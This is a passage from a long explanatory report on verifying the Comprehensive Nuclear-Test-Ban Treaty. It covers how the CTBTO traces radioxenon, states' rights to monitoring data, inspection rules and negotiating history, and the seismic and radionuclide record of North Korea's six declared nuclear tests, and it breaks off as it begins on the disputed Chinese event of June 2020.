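If a sample contains something unusual, the IDC uses atmospheric transport modelling to work out where the air came from. A computer uses recorded winds to follow imaginary particles backwards from the station, starting when the station collected the sample. The particles spread out as they go, so the result is a map of places and times from which material could have reached the station.

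For each place and time, the model also gives a dilution factor, the fraction of a release that would have ended up in each cubic metre of sampled air after radioactive decay. Dividing the measured concentration by this factor gives the size of the release:

release = concentration ÷ dilution factor

Analysts can't tell from one sample alone whether it came from a weak source nearby or a strong one far away. Suppose a station measures 0.001 becquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre. If the xenon came from a nearby isotope plant, the dilution factor might be 10⁻¹⁵ per cubic metre, which would mean a release of 10¹² becquerels. If it came from a test site much farther away, the factor might be 10⁻¹⁸, and the release would have to be a thousand times as large.

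More samples narrow down the possible sources. If several stations detected the gas, the source must be somewhere that could have supplied them all in the right amounts. A station that detected nothing can rule out places from which the gas would have reached it. But errors in the wind estimates grow with each day the model goes back, and the gas may have leaked over hours or days rather than all at once.

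Analysts can also start from a seismic event in the REB and ask whether gas released there could have reached the station at the time it was detected. If the winds rule that out, the gas came from somewhere else. If they allow it, the event is a possible but unproven source. The CTBTO gives member states the software for this work, WEB-GRAPE, so they can test other sources and release times themselves.

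## Who sees the data and who judges a violation

The IDC's bulletins give the time, place and size of an event, but the treaty leaves each state to decide whether it was a nuclear test. The parties have to judge together only if one of them takes a complaint to the Executive Council.

### What each state is entitled to

These are the main clauses in the treaty text that the CTBTO publishes:

| Clause | What a state may do |
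|---|---|
| Article IV, paragraph 18 | See all data available to the IDC |
| Article IV, paragraph 14(e) and (f) | Receive raw recordings as well as finished products, on equal terms with every other party |
| Protocol, Part I, paragraph 18 | Receive the standard products free and make its own final judgement |
| Protocol, Part I, paragraph 19 | Ask for an in-depth study to improve the measurements of an event |
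| Protocol, Part I, paragraph 20 | Subscribe to data, search the archive and ask for help in identifying an event |
| Protocol, Part I, paragraph 21 | Have the IDC screen events by the state's own criteria |
| Protocol, Part I, paragraph 22(b) | Have the IDC install and run the state's own software |
| Article IV, paragraphs 5 and 37 | Use its own satellites and other technical means, and cite them in a request for an inspection |

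Under paragraph 18 of the Protocol, governments judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The IDC's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", so a government can call an event a test even if the IDC has screened it out as an earthquake, and another government can look at the same recordings and disagree.

National screening lets a state set its own level of caution. For example, a government worried about one test site could ask the IDC to flag every event near it, including those the standard criteria would remove. The IDC would do this automatically and free of charge.

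When a state asks the IDC's experts to help identify an event, it can give them its own data. The result counts as that state's product, so the IDC doesn't issue a conclusion of its own. But all the other parties may see the result, which means a government can't have the IDC investigate a rival in secret.

The treaty also limits what states may do with the data. Under Article II, paragraph 7, states must keep confidential anything they receive "in confidence" and use it only for purposes connected with the treaty. The CTBTO must also protect what it learns about civil and military activities.

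### Accounts, contracts and press releases

The CTBTO already gives signatories the access that the treaty promises to parties. Each government names the people who may use the CTBTO's secure website, usually staff at its national data centre. Floyd told Chernenko that Russia's data go to all 188 signatories, including the United States, which has never ratified the treaty.

Researchers without such an account can apply to the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC), through which the CTBTO provides data for scientific projects. Access is free, but researchers have to sign a contract that limits how they can use the data. A scientist who doubts a published result may therefore need their own contract to check it.

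Journalists and the public mostly see what the CTBTO announces and what governments or researchers publish. They can also use recordings from the many auxiliary seismic stations that belong to open earthquake networks. Radionuclide data are the data that can show whether an explosion was nuclear, but they have far fewer public substitutes.

In April 2026 Floyd told reporters that if a country developing a nuclear weapon tested one, "it will be known to all", according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). That is probably true of a large explosion, because public seismometers would record it too, but people outside government would depend on what officials chose to tell them about a small one.

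### Should the data be open to everyone?

If the data were public, independent scientists could check an accusation within days, without a government's permission or a contract. This would help people in countries whose governments have few experts and make it harder for any government to cite the recordings selectively. The treaty doesn't clearly forbid publishing the data. Its duty of confidentiality covers information given in confidence, and Article IV, paragraph 10 protects the exchange of data for science.

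The best argument against putting every reading online is that host states might then send less data. Sensors built to detect nuclear tests also record rocket accidents, military explosions and gas from medical isotope plants. Russia objected to the CTBTO's interest in the Nyonoksa accident even though the data went only to member states.

Another worry is that public data would help a state hide a test by showing which stations were out of order and how noisy the others were. Russia, China and the United States can already see this. Full publication would mainly inform states that have not signed the treaty, but these include North Korea, the only country known to have tested this century.

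Open data would also bring false alarms. About 5,000 events a year remain "not screened out", and anyone could present one of them as a suspected test. Experts could answer such claims more easily if they could point to public recordings, so the risk of false alarms seems a weaker reason for secrecy.

Publishing seismic data after a few months would avoid most of these problems and still let scientists check old claims. The delayed data would be of little use in a crisis, when governments have to decide within days. Radionuclide data would need more care because they reveal more about the host's civil industry.

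### How the negotiators divided the work

According to the Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, Sweden, Egypt and Brazil led a campaign for an existing organisation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to do the whole job. The IAEA's governing board can find a state in breach of its nuclear safeguards and report it to the UN Security Council. The United States and China strongly opposed giving the IAEA this role, and most other countries were undecided. The IAEA presented its case four times between February 1994 and December 1995, but the negotiators created a separate organisation in Vienna, where the IAEA is also based.

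They argued much harder about "national technical means", a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence-gathering equipment. China and Pakistan opposed using information gathered this way to trigger inspections, because only a few countries had it and they could use it selectively. They wanted the IMS to have its own satellites instead, but most countries did not want to pay for them. The United States insisted on using its own information and called the issue a "treaty breaker".

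France suggested allowing both kinds of evidence but giving them different weight. South Africa went further and proposed that the CTBTO evaluate national intelligence objectively, which would have made the organisation a judge of at least some of the evidence. The United States rejected both ideas, partly because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had hinted that if it accepted either one, they would refuse to tell the Senate that the treaty was verifiable. The Senate still voted against ratifying the treaty in 1999.

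The final text lets states use information from national technical means if they obtain it in line with "generally recognized principles of international law". The Russians understood this to exclude espionage. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the last year of talks, also assured delegations that an inspection request would have to rest on objective information. China accepted this and turned to the rules for approving inspections.

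The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the Executive Council voted to stop them, a rule negotiators called a "red light". The CTBTO's staff could then have sent a team on their own initiative to investigate a strange event. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel feared harassment and spying on military sites, so they wanted a "green light" rule, under which no inspection could begin until two-thirds or three-quarters of the Council had approved it.

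Iran and Australia each proposed a two-stage compromise. Under Iran's version, a short first inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council objected, but a longer and more intrusive one would need two-thirds in favour. Australia's version would have made the first stage harder to start if the evidence came only from national technical means.

Ramaker chose to require the Council's approval for an inspection by a simple majority, or 26 of its 51 members. China replied that approving an inspection was a matter of substance and should need two-thirds, or 34 votes. The United States and China held direct talks in August 1996 and both accepted 30. Ramaker had already declared the negotiations over, so he presented the change as "procedural", although the Acronym Institute calls it the only substantive amendment to his June text.

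### From suspicion to inspection

The following procedure cannot operate until the treaty is in force. Parties should first try to clear up a suspicion by talking, though they may request an inspection at any time. A party that receives a question from another must answer within 48 hours. The party asking can also seek relevant information from the CTBTO's Director-General or send its question through the Executive Council. If it still finds the answers unsatisfactory, it can request a Council meeting.

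A request for an inspection can rely on IMS data, national technical means or both. It starts a strict timetable:

| Deadline | Step | Article IV, paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it | 40 |
| 6 hours after the request | The accused state receives it | 40 |
| 24 hours after the request | All parties receive it | 40 |
| 72 hours after the Director-General asks for an explanation | The accused state replies | 43 |
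| 96 hours after the request | The Council votes | 46 |
| 6 days after the request | The inspectors arrive in the country | 53 |
| 25 days after approval | The inspectors send a progress report | 47 |
| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days | 49 |

Speed matters because xenon-133 loses more than half its radioactivity in six days, and the small aftershocks that can guide inspectors to an explosion site also fade.

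An inspection needs 30 votes in favour, however many members take part, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. This means 22 members can block an inspection without openly opposing it. Stopping one that has begun is harder, because after the progress report it continues unless at least 26 members vote to end it. Drilling, the most intrusive step, needs 26 votes in favour.

Inspectors may search a single area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The host must let them do their work, but it can restrict access to protect military secrets unrelated to the inspection. If it does, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has complied with the treaty. The host can also refuse an observer from the accusing state, though the inspectors must record the refusal.

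If the Council finds an inspection request frivolous or abusive, it can make the state that filed it pay for the preparations, and can suspend that state's right to request inspections or sit on the Council.

### Who decides after the inspectors return

The inspectors report facts, including how much access they had, and may attach their disagreements. The accused state sees a draft and has 48 hours to comment. The report then goes to every party, along with any laboratory results and relevant IMS data.

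The Executive Council, not the inspection team, must then consider whether a state has broken the treaty. Sending inspectors takes 30 votes, but acting on what they find normally takes 34, because decisions of substance need two-thirds of all Council members. The Council can ask the state to correct the problem, or it can refer the case to the Conference, where all parties have a seat.

If a state fails to do what the Council or the Conference asks, the Conference can suspend that state's rights under the treaty. If a breach might damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference can also recommend collective measures that are consistent with international law, such as sanctions. It tries to reach consensus first, but after 24 hours it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

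The Conference, or the Council in an urgent case, can also take the matter to the United Nations. An earlier draft named the General Assembly and the Security Council. According to the Acronym Institute, the negotiators removed both names because several states worried about bias and the vetoes of the five declared nuclear powers. The change lets the parties choose which UN body to take a case to, but only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of the five can still veto them.

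### The exercise in Namibia

IMS data can point to a suspicious event, but the CTBTO (2025) says final confirmation must come from what inspectors find on the ground. The CTBTO cannot yet carry out inspections, so it holds large exercises. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes the latest as only the third in the organisation's 30 years, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

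The Namibian exercise began on 10 October 2026 and was due to end on 20 November. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the CTBTO shipped and flew in about 150 tonnes of equipment and set up a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Signatory states nominated the people who played the inspectors, and outside evaluators observed them.

The teams searched about 900 square kilometres of the Erongo region for planted sites, according to Hartman (2026), *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*. This is close to the largest area the treaty allows. The cost in the headline is 150 million Namibian dollars, or roughly 8 to 10 million US dollars.

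The exercise used no nuclear material. Experts wrote a scenario and placed physical evidence in the desert for the inspectors to find. Floyd told Chernenko that other participants played the inspected state and the countries that had asked for the inspection, and confirmed that Russian experts were taking part. Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)* also included plans for a support centre in Vienna to help the team in the field.

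An exercise like this can show whether the equipment works in a desert and whether the team can find evidence in the time allowed. It's a poorer test of how a real suspect would behave, because Namibia volunteered to host it and the "inspected state" had no bomb programme to protect. It also can't show whether 30 governments would vote to send inspectors to Russia or China.

The CTBTO has overclaimed on this point before. Zerbo said the exercise in Jordan, which involved more than 200 experts and four years of preparation, had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us" (IPS, *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test*, 2014). It did not show that, because inspectors can only search for an explosion that someone already suspects. Oleg Rozhkov, who directs the CTBTO's inspection division, is more careful, and says on the CTBTO's website that the exercise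 in Namibia should also show what needs improvement.

### Does staying neutral keep rivals in the system?

Supporters of the present division argue that governments that distrust each other can still trust a body that never accuses anyone. Some evidence supports this. Since 2019 the US State Department has publicly voiced concern about Russian and Chinese activities at their test sites, as AP reports, yet all three countries remain members and host stations. Russia has kept sending data since withdrawing its ratification. If the accusations had come from the CTBTO, Russia would have had more reason to stop.

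However, the CTBTO's neutrality has not always been enough to keep data coming in. Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data after the Nyonoksa accident in 2019, even though the CTBTO had not accused anyone of a nuclear test. A government may object to the data themselves, regardless of who interprets them.

The other main argument is that no vote can suppress the evidence. Member states routinely receive the recordings, so the Council could refuse an inspection but could not stop a government from studying the event or publishing its conclusions. The protection is incomplete, because the Conference could suspend the rights of a state that had failed to correct a breach, perhaps including its access to data, and a country that hosts a station can withhold data before they reach Vienna.

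### Does uncertainty help the violator?

Critics reply that a guilty government can deny a violation if no international body is entitled to contradict it. Its allies can accept the denial, and countries that don't want to take sides can say the experts disagree. The American accusation about an event in China in June 2020 has left other governments in roughly this position.

A verdict from the CTBTO would add little after a large test, because the recordings would already convince most governments. It would also add little after a very small event, because the data would be inconclusive. It would matter most for events between these extremes, when independent experts largely agree but a powerful state disputes their conclusion. Such cases may be rare, but they are also the ones in which a government would most want to avoid a verdict.

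The critics have a stronger case when they say that strong states dominate the interpretation. Every member gets the same IMS data, but only a few have good satellites, intelligence agencies and large teams of seismologists. Free help from the IDC narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because its experts may be unable to check a claim based on secret intelligence. The Council's rules also favour strong states, because each region must consider nuclear capabilities when filling at least a third of its seats, and may also consider monitoring stations, expertise and contributions to the budget.

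### When the chemical weapons body began naming culprits

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) once had a similar division of labour in Syria. Its fact-finding mission, which began in 2014, could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons but not who had used them. From 2015 a joint investigation with the United Nations named those responsible, until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in late 2017.

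In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to give the task to their own secretariat. Its new investigation team reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team later attributed attacks on Saraqib and Douma to Syrian forces and one on Marea to Islamic State.

In response to the findings, OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in April 2021, the first time they had done this to any country. The Assad government refused to work with the team, and both it and Russia rejected the findings against Syrian forces. Russia also opposed the budgets that paid for the investigations, and members more often voted on decisions they had usually taken by consensus. Neither country left the convention, which suggests that a secretariat can name a culprit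 without causing the states that object to leave.

The comparison only partly supports the critics of separation, because the cases differ. After a chemical attack, investigators may have to work out which side in a war was responsible. The location of an underground explosion usually makes the responsible state obvious, so the dispute is over whether the explosion was nuclear. Syria also didn't host a large part of the network that supplied the evidence, whereas Russia hosts 32 IMS facilities and could do much more damage by withdrawing its cooperation.

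CTBT parties would also find it much harder to change the rules. The OPCW's members needed only a two-thirds majority to give their secretariat the new task. The CTBT's Protocol expressly leaves final judgement to states, and under Article VII, paragraph 5, an amendment fails if any party votes against it.

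## North Korea's six tests

North Korea declared six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, all at its Punggye-ri site in the north-east. The country hosts no IMS stations, so the network had to record every explosion from abroad.

| Date | IDC magnitude (mb) | Calculated yield, kilotons | IMS stations that recorded it | Delay before the first automatic result | Radionuclides found by the IMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
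| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3–1.2 | 22 | Under 2 hours | Xenon-133 in Canada, from 12 days later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.52 | 1.2–4.2 | 61 | 1.5 hours | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4–14 | 96 | Just over 1 hour | Xenon-131m and xenon-133 in Japan, 55 days later, then in Russia |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 3–12 | 77 | About 1 hour | Inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7–25 | Over 100 | Short, but no figure given | None reported |
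| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160–540 | 134 | About 1 hour | None |

The yields come from the formula introduced earlier, mb = A + 0.75 × log10(Y). The lower figure in each range uses the value of A for Lop Nor, and the higher one uses the value for Nevada. Seismologists don't know the right value for Punggye-ri, because North Korea has published no measured yields to calibrate it with.

Published estimates mostly fall within or close to these ranges. *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (De Geer, 2012) cites 0.9 kilotons for the first test and 4.6 for the second. South Korea put the third at 6 to 9 kilotons. *North Korea's Nuclear Test* (Kristensen, 2009) notes press reports of a much higher Russian defence ministry estimate for the second test, in 2009, of 10 to 20 kilotons. Even with the Nevada value of A, 10 kilotons should have produced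 a magnitude of 4.8, so the Russian figure was almost certainly too high.

### 2006: one gas at one distant station

On 3 October 2006 North Korea announced a nuclear test, which it carried out six days later. The IMS was about 60 per cent complete, but 13 primary stations recorded the explosion. An event needs only three to enter the REB. According to CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*, analysts hurried their review because of member states' interest and sent it out on 11 October. The review placed the explosion within an area of 880 square kilometres, small enough for an on-site inspection.

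The low yield made some people doubt that the explosion was nuclear, since a state could plausibly bury several hundred tonnes of chemical explosive. Particle stations in Japan and Alaska found nothing, even after laboratories re-measured the filters. Only ten of the 40 planned xenon systems were running, and none was near North Korea. The nearest one downwind was at Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 km away.

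Three CTBTO scientists, Saey, Becker and Wotawa, described the modelling in 2007. They assumed that the site had released 10¹⁵ becquerels of xenon-133 at the moment of the explosion and followed the gas forward on the recorded winds. In the model, the gas reached Yellowknife on 22 October and peaked on the 23rd and 27th. The station measured peaks on 21 and 25 October, also four days apart but two days earlier than in the model. The model still produced a double peak when they delayed the release by up to two days, so they thought that mountain ranges along the route had shaped it. The double peak is therefore poor evidence of when the gas escaped.

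The most obvious civil source was the isotope plant at Chalk River, Ontario, which produces most of the xenon normally found at Yellowknife. Stocki, Ungar and colleagues (2011), in *North Korean nuclear test of October 9th, 2006*, first checked their model against raised xenon levels measured at Yellowknife in March 2005. A simulated release from Chalk River, more than 2,900 km away, reproduced those levels well.

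They then modelled three explanations for the October 2006 measurements: a steady release from Chalk River, a sudden release from the North Korean test site, and a slow leak there that peaked two days after the test. The measurements fit a release from the test site but not one from Chalk River. The plant's records supported this, showing weekly xenon releases of 5 to 44 terabecquerels in the period up to 21 October, far below its largest weekly release.

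The Canadian team took the time and place of the North Korean release from the seismic data. The modelling therefore shows that a known explosion could account for the gas, but not that analysts could have traced the gas to Punggye-ri without the seismic data. The CTBTO also reported only one isotope, xenon-133, so analysts couldn't use an isotope ratio to date the release or to tell whether it came from a bomb or a reactor.

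Better evidence came from outside the IMS. Ringbom, Elmgren and colleagues (2009), in *Measurements of radioxenon in ground level air in South Korea*, analysed air collected in South Korea soon after the test, then measured the normal background at the same place over the winter. They concluded that the xenon in the earlier samples strongly indicated a nuclear explosion. American intelligence had also found traces of radioactivity, according to unnamed US officials cited in AsiaNews' *Washington* (2006) on 14 October.

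The Security Council condemned the test that same day, a week before the xenon reached Yellowknife. The CTBTO was more cautious, and in 2008 it described the Yellowknife reading as "consistent with a hypothesized release" from North Korea. Its current overview, *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, says the reading confirmed that the test was nuclear. That conclusion is sound because of the South Korean samples, but the Yellowknife reading alone would be weak evidence for it.

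### 2009: a larger test and no xenon

By 2009 the IMS had 130 seismic stations, up from 89, and 22 xenon systems, some of them in Japan, Russia and China. Member states received the first automatic result at 02:24 GMT, before North Korea announced its test that year, according to CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009). The reviewed bulletin followed within 48 hours. CTBTO's *Next phase in the analysis of the announced DPRK nuclear test* reported that the signals were clearly those of an explosion but also had some features typical of an earthquake.

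The CTBTO expected any xenon that leaked from the explosion to reach stations in Japan, Russia and the Philippines between 1 and 3 June (*Homing in on the event*, 2009). None of the stations detected xenon from the test.

De Geer thought this should have surprised nobody. Seismologists estimated that the 2009 explosion was about 550 metres deep, compared with 200 metres in 2006, and North Korea could learn from its earlier leak. An on-site inspection would have had a good chance of finding the gas. By his account, cracks above the explosion could have released air with several thousand becquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre two weeks later, millions of times the detection limit of IMS equipment. There might still have been enough to measure after four months.

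A test has to be very well sealed to prevent a nearby station downwind from detecting its xenon. In *A Consideration of Radioxenon Detections Around the Korean Peninsula*, Goodwin, Britton and Davies calculated that the station at Takasaki in Japan could detect xenon-133 from a 100-kiloton test if only 0.005 per cent of it escaped and took about a day to arrive. A smaller explosion makes less xenon, so a larger share would have to escape to be detected, about 0.1 per cent for a 4.6-kiloton test. The CTBTO's calculations for the xenon network had assumed that 10 per cent would escape.

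Governments still concluded that the explosion was nuclear. To fake it, North Korea would have had to fire well over 1,000 tonnes of chemical explosive at once underground, and it had already shown it could make a bomb. In June 2009 the Security Council unanimously condemned the test. In its 2006 resolution, the Council had referred to a nuclear test "proclaimed" by North Korea, but it now referred to one "conducted" by North Korea, even though no xenon had been detected this time.

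On the day of the explosion, the CTBTO wrote in its technical account that the nuclear character was "yet to be established". But Tibor Tóth, then its Executive Secretary, accepted North Korea's claim that it was nuclear and condemned it as a serious violation of the norm against testing. His successor was more careful after the January 2016 test, and began his criticism with "If confirmed as a nuclear test" (CTBTO (2016)).

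### The test that may not have happened

In May 2010 stations around North Korea detected radioactive material, but nobody had noticed an explosion and North Korea had not announced one. De Geer, a physicist at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, argued that the material came from a small nuclear test on about 11 May.

He relied on measurements from four stations. A South Korean national station at Geojin found xenon-133 and four times as much xenon-135. Takasaki found xenon-133 a few days later. The IMS particle stations at Okinawa and Ussuriysk, in Russia, found lanthanum-140, a decay product of barium-140, and Okinawa also found barium-140. Winds had carried much of the sampled air over North Korea.

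Xenon-135 has a half-life of nine hours, so the gas detected at Geojin must have been produced recently. If it was a few days old, its initial ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 was several hundred, about a hundred times the measured ratio. A normal power reactor produces a ratio of 0.3 to 0.5.

The barium was even more suggestive. It forms when xenon-140 decays, which has a half-life of only 13.6 seconds, so De Geer thought that xenon had escaped almost immediately. The stations found none of the iodine or tellurium that a reactor accident usually releases, so he thought the rock had held back everything else, as can happen in a shallow underground test. He dated the event to 10 or 11 May from the ratio of lanthanum-140 to barium-140, which rises at a known rate.

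The argument had two weaknesses. The Geojin readings came from a South Korean legislator, and De Geer had to estimate the sampling times and margins of error himself. There was also no known seismic signal, and by his own figures this meant an ordinary explosion could have been no larger than about 50 tonnes.

Seismologists soon lowered that limit. In a 2012 reply in the same journal, Schaff, Kim and Richards searched recordings from a station in north-eastern China for signals that resembled North Korea's known tests. They found none on the days in question and concluded that no ordinary explosion larger than about a tonne had taken place near the test site then. In 2015 Zhang and Wen reported a tiny seismic event there on 12 May 2010 and interpreted it as an explosion of about three tonnes. Kim, Richards and colleagues re-examined it in 2017 and concluded that it was an earthquake.

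The claim remains unproven. The isotopes are hard to explain without an explosion, but the seismic evidence is consistent with only a very small or heavily decoupled one. The CTBTO's overview lists only the six declared tests.

### 2013: xenon after 55 days

The third test eventually produced the network's best radionuclide evidence. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) records that 94 seismic and two infrasound stations detected the explosion. Analysts worked around the clock and finished the reviewed bulletin by the following afternoon. A month later, the radionuclide stations had still detected nothing that analysts could attribute to the test.

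In early April, the Takasaki station, about 1,000 km from the test site, detected xenon-131m and xenon-133. Ussuriysk detected lower levels a few days later. CTBTO (2013) announced that the ratio of the two isotopes pointed to nuclear fission more than 50 days before the first detection. The test had taken place 55 days before that detection.

Decay alone halves the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m about every nine days, so after 55 days the ratio is less than a fiftieth of its original value. It falls even further if the gas stays underground with the other debris, because iodine-131 there keeps decaying into more xenon-131m. A reactor that was still running would have added fresh xenon-133 and made the mixture look younger.

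The ratio gives the age of the fission but doesn't show that a bomb caused it. A reactor that had shut down weeks earlier could release a similar mixture. Mika Nikkinen, a CTBTO radionuclide expert, said at the time that his colleagues were still ruling out other sources and had no information about such a release.

*Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* later concluded that the test was the likely source. Neither station had recorded that combination of isotopes at any other time, and the winds were consistent with a release from Punggye-ri about seven weeks after the explosion. Explaining the measurements required more than one release, each of about 7 × 10¹¹ becquerels of xenon-131m. For a 10-kiloton explosion, that would be roughly 1 to 10 per cent of the xenon-131m produced. The isotope ratios could not show whether the bomb used plutonium or uranium.

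Nobody outside North Korea knows why the gas came out so late. The CTBTO mentioned two possibilities, slow seepage through the rock and human activity at the site, such as work in the tunnels. Later modelling also found a second possible source region near the border between China and Mongolia, partly because of xenon from civil plants. Punggye-ri is much more likely because the xenon matches the date of the test, 55 days before the detection. Without a known explosion on that date, analysts would have had several possible sources for the xenon.

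Governments judged the test without waiting for the xenon evidence. During urgent consultations, members of the Security Council called it a grave violation of earlier resolutions, and the Council formally condemned it on 7 March, a month before the xenon arrived. According to DFAT's *Detection and Analysis of the DPRK Nuclear Test in February 2013*, Australia's national geological agency assessed the test using data from the IMS and from its own stations, and the Australian government called the test a clear breach of the Council's resolutions.

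### Two tests in 2016

After the January 2016 test, North Korea claimed to have exploded a hydrogen bomb. The seismic data did not support this claim, because the explosion was about as strong as the one in 2013. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Claims Hydrogen Bomb Test* compared the new magnitude of 4.85 with 5.1 for the 2013 test, which would make the 2013 bomb about twice as powerful. But the IDC's figure for 2013 was 4.9. The 5.1 probably came from another agency's scale, and magnitudes from different scales can't be compared directly.

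The IDC's analysts classified the event as a man-made explosion within two days. Two months later, the CTBTO had several xenon readings that could have come from the test or from other sources, and it called them "not conclusive" in *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016). The readings showed raised levels of xenon-133 but not of the other isotopes, so there was no isotope ratio for dating the xenon.

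The September test was larger, and more than 100 stations contributed to the analysis. The CTBTO briefed member states about eight hours after the explosion, according to its *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016). It has reported no radionuclide finding from the test.

### 2017: how large was the bomb?

The sixth test was by far the largest. The automatic system first gave it a magnitude of 5.8, using 36 stations. Analysts raised this to 6.1 after they had added more data, as CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) explains, and the US Geological Survey gave it 6.3. These differences look small, but each rise of 0.3 units multiplies the estimated yield by 2.5. The choice of A matters just as much. The formula gives these yields, in kilotons:

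| Value of A | mb 5.8 | mb 6.1 | mb 6.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.45 (Lop Nor) | 60 | 160 | 290 |
| 4.30 (Novaya Zemlya) | 100 | 250 | 460 |
| 4.05 (Nevada) | 220 | 540 | 1,000 |

NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* used 4.3 and a magnitude of 6.1 to estimate a yield of 250 kilotons. KGOU (2017), an American public radio station, reported independent estimates of 120 to 160 kilotons, and said the CTBTO had taken the unusual step of publishing its own range, 100 to 600 kilotons. The CTBTO's range best reflects how uncertain a yield estimate is when it relies on magnitude alone.

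Comparisons between tests at the same site are more reliable because A cancels out. The 2017 explosion was one magnitude unit larger than the one in September 2016, which makes it roughly 20 times as powerful if the two were about equally deep.

North Korea again claimed a hydrogen bomb. NORSAR said seismic waves can't be used to tell a hydrogen bomb from an ordinary fission bomb, but found the claim more credible this time because of the explosion's size. 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017) says the device probably used some fusion, though not necessarily in the two-stage design of modern hydrogen bombs.

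Eight and a half minutes after the explosion, the IMS recorded a second event. Lassina Zerbo, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, told journalists that a test normally causes a series of aftershocks, but this was a single event (Reuters, *CTBTO says North Korea nuclear test 'much larger' than previous events*, 2017). 38 North suggested that the cause was more likely a landslide or other ground movement than a second, small explosion.

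By 7 September the CTBTO had ruled out an explosion as the cause of the event. Cross-correlation placed it at about the same spot as the test. The following April, after more than 30 further aftershocks, the organisation said the evidence pointed to a cavity collapse. An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity full of hot gas and melted rock, and the cavity's roof can fall in as the pressure drops. The event had a magnitude of about 4.1, the same as the 2006 test, so a seismologist who looked only at its size could have mistaken it for another small nuclear test.

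A collapse can open paths for gas to escape, but the IMS found no radioactivity from the explosion or the later events. South Korea's nuclear safety agency, however, measured 0.43 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre, according to the Korea Post. The agency later attributed the gas to North Korea after detecting it nine times on land and four times at sea. The level was not remarkable, since Goodwin and colleagues found that most xenon-133 readings at Takasaki in 2019, a year without a known test, were below 0.5 millibecquerels. They also showed that gas from the test site can mix with gas from North Korea's Yongbyon reactor before it reaches Japan.

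### What the CTBTO stated and what the Security Council decided

| Test | What the CTBTO stated | Security Council resolution | Days after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The xenon was consistent with a release from North Korea | 1718 | 5 |
| 2009 | An explosion, whose nuclear character was not yet established | 1874 | 18 |
| 2013 | The xenon fitted fission at the time of the test, but other sources were not yet excluded | 2094 | 23 |
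| January 2016 | A man-made explosion, with inconclusive xenon readings | 2270 | 56 |
| September 2016 | An event very close to the site of the January explosion | 2321 | 82 |
| 2017 | A man-made explosion, with no radioactivity detected | 2375 | 8 |

The Council adopted all six resolutions unanimously, with Russia and China voting in favor. It never needed radionuclide evidence from the IMS. Both times the IMS found convincing xenon, the Council had already voted.

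In 2017 the CTBTO stated that an explosion can be classified as nuclear only after radioactivity matching the explosion is detected in the air. Four of North Korea's six tests never met that standard, yet the CTBTO's overview now calls all six nuclear test explosions. That conclusion is reasonable given all the evidence, but it goes further than the IMS data and depends partly on North Korea's own statements.

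### How much six detections prove

Floyd cites the network's detection of every declared North Korean test, "including the smallest", as proof that it works. The record supports him on large and medium explosions. In 2009 and 2013, member states had the first results before North Korea announced the tests, so the software had found the explosions without relying on the announcements. The network had no stations in North Korea, though Wonju in South Korea and Ussuriysk in Russia are close by.

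The number of stations that recorded the tests is stronger evidence of the network's reliability than the fact that it detected all six. If the network missed a third of such tests at random, it would still have about a 9 per cent chance of detecting six in a row. Detection requires only three primary stations, so when dozens of stations record an explosion, the network could lose many of them and still detect it.

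These were also easy cases. North Korea used the same site each time, so after 2006 analysts knew where to look and had earlier recordings to compare. There is no sign that it tried to weaken the seismic signal by decoupling. The first test was close to the network's stated threshold of 500 tonnes, and the other five were well above it. A list of declared tests can't show how many undeclared ones the network has missed, and the dispute over whether North Korea tested in 2010 shows how hard it is to confirm or rule out a very small test.

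The xenon record is much weaker than the seismic one. The IMS detected xenon after the 2006 test with only ten xenon systems, but found none after the 2009 test with 22. How well North Korea sealed its tunnels evidently mattered more than the number of stations. A more careful state might leak no gas, and then only an on-site inspection could provide physical proof.

North Korea wanted the world to know about its nuclear tests and didn't deny them, so other governments never had to prove to it that a test had happened. They could still argue about the size of the bombs and whether one was a hydrogen bomb.

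## The disputed event of 22 June 2020

The United States accuses China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Unlike North Korea, which announced its nuclear tests, China denies having carried out any since 1996. The accusation concerns a seismic signal with waves roughly a twentieth as high as those from North Korea's smallest declared test.

### A date but no time

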